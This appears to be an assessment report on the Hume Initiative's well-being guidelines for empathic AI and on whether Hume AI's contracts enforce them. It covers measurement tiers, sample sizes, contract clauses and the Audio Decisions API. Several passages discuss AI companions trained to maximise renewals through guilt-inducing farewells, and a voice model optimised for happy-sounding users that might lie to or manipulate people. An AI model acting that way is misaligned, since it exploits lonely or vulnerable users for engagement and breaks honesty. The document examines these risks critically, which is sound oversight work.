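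The Hume Initiative defines well-being as "the experience of living a good life". No single measure captures this, so the Initiative recommends combining several and checking that an improvement in one does not worsen another. The measures include self-reports, in which people answer questions about themselves, and objective proxies, such as sleep quality, which a developer can record without asking people how they feel. The Initiative sorts both kinds into three tiers.

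| Tier | Self-reports | Objective proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1: day-to-day | Present emotions; mental health questionnaires | Facial and vocal expressions; harmful behaviour, such as substance abuse |
| 2: longer-term | Emotions over the past day, week or month; life satisfaction; altruism | Physical health; progress towards goals; job loss and other bad outcomes; accurate beliefs |
| 3: less direct | Satisfaction with the product; repeated informed consent | Heart rate variability, sweating and other bodily signs |

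Product satisfaction is in Tier 3 because people can be satisfied with something that harms them. The Initiative gives tobacco as an example. It also advises developers to measure emotions in the days or weeks after use where possible, since an app that improves someone's mood at first can still leave them worse off later.

Vocal expression is a convenient Tier 1 measure for a voice product, which already records it, but using it risks circularity. If the model misclassifies polite voices as happy, it will overstate both users' happiness and the product's success. The Initiative advises pairing expressions with self-reports, but its minimum standards do not require this, so an assessor should insist on at least one self-report.

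### How much to measure

How much measurement an app needs depends on how many people use it each day and how risky it is. An app is low-risk only if its field is low-risk and people use it for less than 30 minutes a day on average. Use of 30 to 60 minutes makes it at least medium-risk, and more than an hour makes it high-risk in any field. The measurement advice does not say which fields belong to which level.

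The table shows the minimum number of measures, how many of them must come from Tier 1, and how many randomly chosen users the developer must track. "Public" means the developer must also publish anonymised results. The web copy of the Initiative's table runs the cells together, so their positions here are inferred from their order, and developers should confirm them with the Initiative.

| Daily users | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
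|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Informed consent is enough | 1 measure; every user weekly | 1 measure (Tier 1); every user weekly |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 measure; 20 users weekly | 1 measure (Tier 1); 40 users weekly | 2 measures (1 Tier 1); every user weekly |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 measure (Tier 1); 50 users weekly | 2 measures (1 Tier 1); 100 users daily | 3 measures (1 Tier 1); 500 users daily |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 measures (1 Tier 1); 200 users weekly | 3 measures (1 Tier 1); 300 users daily | 4 measures (2 Tier 1); 1,000 users daily; public |
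| 100,000 to 1 million | 2 measures (1 Tier 1); 400 users daily | 3 measures (2 Tier 1); 1,000 users daily; public | 4 measures (2 Tier 1, 1 more from Tier 1 or 2); 4,000 users daily; public |
| Over 1 million | 2 measures (both Tier 1); 2,000 users daily; public | 3 measures (2 Tier 1); 5,000 users daily; public | 4 measures (2 Tier 1, 1 more from Tier 1 or 2); 10,000 users daily; public |

Average use can hide the people most at risk. If 90% of users spend 10 minutes a day on an app and the other 10% spend two and a half hours, the average is only 24 minutes, so in a low-risk field the app would count as low-risk. The rule also depends on who counts as a user. In the insurer's call centre, a caller may use the system for eight minutes, while an employee uses it all day. The cautious choice is to count the employees, which makes the system high-risk.

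### An example with 50,000 daily users

Suppose the voice companion for people over 65 now has 50,000 daily users, who talk to it for an average of 70 minutes a day. That usage time alone makes it high-risk, so the company must track four measures, at least two of them from Tier 1, in at least 1,000 randomly chosen users every day and publish anonymised results. The four measures could be present emotions, mental health (using a short questionnaire), life satisfaction and sleep. If the company sampled 1,000 users each day, each user would answer about once every 50 days on average.

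A low-risk app of the same size would need only two measures in 200 users a week, so its estimates would be less precise. If half the people sampled answer yes to "Did you feel good today?", the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of answers. That gives about 3 percentage points for the companion company's sample of 1,000 people and 7 for the low-risk app's sample of 200.

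The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. If 100 of the 1,000 people belong to a minority, the margin for that minority is about 10 points, so the company would need to combine several days' answers to check for unequal effects. These figures assume that everyone answers. If the loneliest subscribers ignore the questions, a larger sample will not correct the resulting bias.

### What tracking misses

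Tracking can show that subscribers feel better without showing that the companion is the cause. People may subscribe when they are loneliest, for example just after a bereavement, and many would recover somewhat without an app.

Tracking current users also leaves out those who have quit. Suppose 30,000 of the 50,000 users, or 60%, report feeling good. If 5,000 unhappy users then quit, the share rises to 67%, even though nobody feels any better.

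The experiments the Initiative wants before release can avoid both problems. In an A/B test, people are randomly assigned different versions of a product. The companion company could recruit 2,000 volunteers, give the app to a random half and put the rest on a waiting list. After two months it would question everyone in both groups, including those who had stopped using the app. Other influences, such as the season or recovery from grief, should affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference between them would be due to the app. With groups of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. If 55% of the app group and 50% of the waiting list felt good, the company would have reasonable evidence of a benefit, though it would still have to judge whether a 5-point gain substantially outweighed any harm.

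## Whether Hume AI's contracts make the guidelines binding

Such a trial takes months, and the guidelines alone can't force a company to run one. The Hume Initiative calls its recommendations "guideposts" and invites supporters to add their names, but it states no penalty for ignoring them. Any binding duty has to come from Hume AI's contracts. Hume AI has said publicly that customers must follow the guidelines, but its standard contract doesn't mention them, so it is uncertain whether a customer who ignores them breaks the contract.

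### Where Hume AI states the requirement

In its developer documentation, Hume AI requires that "all commercial applications incorporating our APIs adhere to the ethical guidelines" of the Initiative. The quote is from a September 2025 copy of the page. The documentation's index, *Hume API*, still listed that page in June 2026, but whether it is still online is unconfirmed.

The requirement does not cover a student's non-commercial project, and it may not cover some products that Hume AI helped to build. For example, an AI laboratory could pay Hume AI to evaluate a new voice model, use the ratings to shape the model's voice, and then sell the model in an app that does not incorporate Hume AI's APIs.

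In a 2024 email to the *Guardian*, Cowen described a stricter rule, under which developers could deploy only applications listed as supported uses. A developer with an unlisted product could argue under the documentation that it satisfies the six principles, but Cowen's rule would require the developer to wait for the Initiative to add the use to its list.

Customers accept a different document, Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 5. Under clause 17.1, these terms, the privacy policy and any agreements "expressly incorporated by reference" make up the whole agreement between Hume AI and the customer. Cowen's email to a journalist is not part of it. Neither the terms nor Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), a separate list of prohibited uses, names the Initiative. No earlier version of the terms is known to name it.

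### Whether clause 17.4 includes the guidelines

Under clause 17.4, customers also accept any "additional terms, policies, rules, or guidelines applicable to the Service" that Hume AI posts on the Service or links to from it. Hume AI defines the Service to include its website, related websites and APIs, and the documentation site is presumably a related website. Hume AI could therefore argue that posting the requirement on the documentation site made the guidelines part of the contract. It could add that its main website pointed customers to the Initiative. In May 2026, the footer below Hume AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) still listed "The Hume Initiative".

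A customer could reply that the Initiative wrote its guidelines for empathic AI in general, so they are not "applicable to the Service". The customer could also point to the word "expressly" in clause 17.1. New York law governs the contract. Courts there generally hold a party to an outside document only if the contract clearly identifies it, and a catch-all clause and a footer link hardly do that.

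The documentation is better evidence for Hume AI than the footer, because in it the company states a requirement about its own APIs. Hume AI's case is reasonable while that page stays online, but weak if the company has taken it down. Some breaches would also be easier to prove than others. Training an app to maximise engagement plainly conflicts with the guidelines, but a customer whose product did slightly more good than harm could dispute the meaning of "substantially" at length.

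An Order, a signed agreement that overrides the standard terms where they conflict, could name the guidelines or exempt the customer from them. Outsiders can't check, because clause 10.1 makes the terms of every Order confidential. They are also unlikely to learn how a court would read clause 17.4, since most disputes go to arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days.

Other companies avoid the problem by naming their rules in their contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expressly incorporates a named usage policy into its *Commercial terms*. The terms also require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their compliance. MorphCast, which sells emotion recognition software, requires all use to comply with its ethical code and its guidelines for responsible use. An assessor who wants certainty about a Hume AI customer should ask to see a similar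 sentence in the customer's Order that names the guidelines and their date.

### What the contract prohibits without the guidelines

The Acceptable Use Policy is much easier to enforce, because Hume AI wrote it for its own services and clause 17.4 clearly covers it. The table compares the Initiative's main concerns with the nearest rule in the policy or the terms.

| The Initiative's concern | Nearest rule for Hume AI's customers | What the rule leaves out |
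|---|---|---|
| Deception and deepfakes | No impersonation without permission; no copying a voice without clear consent; disclose AI agents | Little |
| Mass surveillance | No deploying "surveillance tools" | Unclear, since the rule appears under interference with systems or users |
| Psychological warfare | No false content that harms public well-being | Campaigns that demoralise people with true material |
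| Emotional manipulation | No action that "risks harm to others" | Manipulation that nobody can show to be harmful |
| Optimising for engagement | None | The whole practice |
| Consent | Customers must hold the consents needed to supply data | Whether people understood what they agreed to |
| Measuring well-being | None | All of it |

The entries under the policy's heading "Manipulate or Abuse Service" concern matters such as fake accounts, exploited credits and election campaigning. None covers manipulating a user's emotions, so the largest gap remains.

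The voice companion for people over 65 satisfies the policy's rules on deception, because the company tells subscribers that they are talking to an AI and doesn't imitate a real person's voice. But the company also rewards the companion for renewals during training, which the principle of emotional primacy forbids and the policy does not. Hume AI could invoke the policy's rule on harm if guilt-inducing farewells made lonely subscribers worse off, but only after someone noticed the harm. The Initiative's principle applies earlier, when the company chooses what to reward.

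### Benchmarks, training data and health data

Some of Hume AI's standard terms make the principles harder to follow. Clause 4.2 forbids customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about the Service. The Hume Initiative wants "replicable" studies of empathic systems, and wants the people affected by these systems to be able to study how the systems behave. A customer who repeated VocalAffectBench, in which Hume AI's model missed every fearful recording, could not publish the result without permission. The ban could also affect the well-being results that the Initiative asks companies with large apps to publish, because a company that reported that Hume AI's vocal scores disagreed with what its users said they felt would be publishing performance information.

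Software companies often include such bans, but Hume AI publishes the same kind of information about its competitors. Its homepage, *Introducing the first audio-native decision model*, ranks voice systems from Google, OpenAI, ElevenLabs, xAI and Qwen. Google's model leads with 3.76, followed by OpenAI's with 3.74.

Hume AI's terms on training data conflict with its own promises. Under clause 7.3, customers give Hume AI a perpetual licence to train its models on their data and to develop new products with it. Yet the company's *API Data Usage Policy* (2023), still online in October 2026, promises not to train its own models on data that customers submit. The documentation page *Privacy* first states that Hume AI trains on anonymised data from its voice interface unless the customer opts out, but later states that it does not train on data submitted through its API.

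Here too, a customer could argue under clause 17.4 that the 2023 promise is a posted policy and therefore part of the contract. But the terms have no rule for conflicts between clause 7.3 and a posted policy. A cautious customer would switch off training in the account settings and have the limit written into an Order.

The licence also makes continuing consent difficult. If a subscriber to the voice companion withdraws consent after a year, the company can stop recording, but Hume AI's licence to the earlier recordings continues even after the contract ends. To meet the transparency principle, the company should tell subscribers this before they agree.

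The Initiative supports health uses under conditions, but Hume AI's standard terms exclude health data. Clause 4.2 prohibits the special categories of data in the EU's data protection law, which include health data, and patient information covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It also excludes data protected by the US law on children's online privacy, which would affect many educational apps. The voice companion would also have trouble complying, since its subscribers are likely to mention their health.

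On its *Privacy* page, Hume AI describes itself as "HIPAA compliant" and invites customers to request the agreement that HIPAA requires of firms handling patient data for others. In its standard terms, however, Hume AI says it is not such a firm, though an Order can presumably lift this exclusion. A clinic should therefore get the signed agreement before sending any recordings, rather than rely on the documentation.

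Clause 4.2 forbids customers to use the Service to provide "any product or service" to third parties. Read literally, this would rule out most consumer apps, including the AI companions that Hume AI advertised in *From cutting edge research to proven applications*. Hume AI presumably doesn't intend that, because clause 4.1 lets customers use the Service to support their own applications. But a company that sells to the public would be safer with an Order that explicitly allows it to do so.

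### Who can enforce the rules

Hume AI can end a customer's access at any time, without notice and for any reason or none. It could therefore cut off an AI companion trained to increase renewals without having to prove that the guidelines are part of the contract.

Whether the guidelines are binding still affects whether a customer gets a refund. Unless an Order provides otherwise, Hume AI refunds prepaid fees when it ends a contract for a reason other than the customer's breach. Suppose the companion company paid $60,000 for a year and Hume AI ended its access after three months because of the training on renewals. Hume AI could keep the remaining $45,000 if the guidelines were binding, but would have to refund it if they were not and the company had broken no other term.

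Hume AI's terms give it the power to act but state no duty to do so. They also give no right of enforcement to the Initiative or to the people whose voices a product analyses. If the companion records a subscriber's daughter without asking, she can complain to Hume AI but can't use its contract to make it act. Privacy law may give her a separate claim.

Detecting a breach would also be difficult. The companion company retrains its model on its own computers, so Hume AI would see the recordings it receives and the scores it returns, but not what the training rewards. The terms do not require customers to report well-being results or submit to an audit. Clause 7.5 allows Hume AI to collect usage data only in anonymised, aggregate form for statistics, which would not help it identify a manipulative customer.

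Hume AI has not committed to publishing refusals, audits or terminations. The outside accounts of the company mention none, but their writers did not set out to find any.

### What outside critics have examined

*I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, written by a developer in May 2024, comes closest to describing enforcement. A Hume AI product manager told the developer that the company vetted every app using its APIs for compliance. The developer welcomed this but doubted that it could continue as the company grew, and asked for details of the process. The doubt is reasonable. If half of Hume AI's claimed 100,000 customers launched an app and each review took an hour, the reviews would keep about 25 people busy full-time for a year.

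Hume AI had announced that it trained its own voice interface "to optimize for positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction". The same developer objected that a system trained this way might lie to people or manipulate them to make them sound happy. Such training is also a problem under the principle of emotional primacy, unless Hume AI checked that people who sounded happier were better off. On inclusivity, the product manager said that the research behind the models had more than a million participants from many countries, but that Hume AI had not explicitly measured neurodiversity, so the large sample does not show whether the models work for neurodiverse people.

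The *Guardian*'s reporter tested the voice demo and noted that the chief executive sat on the Initiative's committee, but did not check whether any customer followed Cowen's rule about listed uses.

In a post about Hume AI's collaboration with Anthropic, McStay and Bakir distinguish weak empathy, which is sensing and responding to emotional states, from strong empathy, which includes sharing feelings and taking moral responsibility for others. In their view, AI is capable only of weak empathy, and the danger is that it will be mistaken for strong empathy. They credit Hume AI with recognising the limits of older emotion theories, but say it still infers emotional states from outward signals. They also warn of addiction, dependency and systems that serve someone other than the user. The last of these is similar to the Initiative's concern about third-party objectives, but the post does not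 examine the guidelines or whether anyone complies with them.

None of these critics audited a product built on Hume AI's models. The only evidence of vetting is the product manager's statement, which is more than two years old and predates the change of chief executive.

### The IEEE's voluntary standards

A company that wants an outside benchmark can also use the IEEE's standards. The IEEE's working group says its 2024 standard on emulated empathy, 7014-2024, is meant to promote "human flourishing" and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. In February 2026 the IEEE approved an extension, 7014.1, for general-purpose AI that acts as a companion, assistant or other partner. McStay chaired the extension's own working group, which had about 70 members, and Ben Bland of the Initiative's committee was vice chair.

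Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the extension's 29 recommended practices. They cover several problems found in the voice companion, including emotional dependency, manipulation and flattery that keeps people engaged. Developers should design for well-being, "not time-on-app". The practices apply from a product's first concept to its withdrawal, a stage the Initiative's principles do not address. Withdrawal matters because a subscriber who talks to a companion every evening could lose it overnight if the company closed.

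The extension suits general chatbots better than the Initiative's guidelines do, because it covers AI partners that emulate empathy whether or not a developer "explicitly designed" them to respond to emotion. The Initiative's guidelines give more specific advice on measurement, so a company that makes AI companions could sensibly use both.

The IEEE's standards are voluntary, so on their own they don't bind Hume AI's customers any more than the Initiative's guidelines do. But the Emotional AI Lab presents 7014.1 as a benchmark that regulators and courts can cite as evidence of reasonable design. Two companies can also make a standard binding by naming it in their contract.

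### The Audio Decisions API

In November 2026, Hume AI launched the Audio Decisions API, which is difficult to vet under the Initiative's lists. A developer sends a recording, a question and a set of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, gives the example "Does the customer sound frustrated?" Other examples are how patient a call centre agent sounds and whether there is a siren in the background.

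A product that uses the API to detect frustration falls under the guidelines, but one that only counts speakers or detects sirens does not.

In Hume AI's initial evaluation, the model matched a listener panel's average judgment 70.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for an individual listener. On an internal set of 6,849 questions, its answer matched the listeners' most common answer 74% of the time when its confidence was 75%. If its judgments of frustration followed the same pattern, a call centre that acted on 1,000 answers at that confidence would go against the listeners' most common answer in about 260 cases. That much disagreement may be acceptable for deciding whether to offer a caller a human agent, but not for deciding an employee's bonus.

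These tests support the claim that a caller *sounds* frustrated. The announcement also mentions "identifying if the caller is frustrated", a stronger claim that agreement among listeners can't establish.

Approving an application once, before launch, is not enough, because developers can later change what they ask the model. Hume AI advertises that developers can add a question with one line of code and change questions in real time. An insurer could win approval for asking whether callers sound frustrated, then add "Does the caller sound ready to accept a smaller refund?" The new question would turn an acceptable use into exploitation without any change to the model or the recordings.

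Questions about agents need similar care. Hume AI suggests searching calls for whether agents sound reassuring, and in October 2026 it promoted its related Expression APIs for finding examples to coach human agents. Such a search is product testing when the agent is an AI, but employee monitoring when the agent is a person. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion tracking at work.

Before analysing old recordings, the call centre would have to ask the people in them for consent, since they probably never agreed to have their emotions analysed. Releasebot quotes Hume AI as saying the model can make an archive of 40,000 recordings searchable in minutes. At the average price in Hume AI's tests, $0.28 per 1,000 questions, one question about each recording would cost about $11 in total, though long calls might cost more.

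Hume AI can detect misuse more easily here than in the voice companion's case, because customers send it their questions. It could screen them for attempts to exploit callers and refuse to answer those. But a question about frustration would pass the screening, and Hume AI would not see whether the insurer used the answer to help the caller or to reduce the refund.
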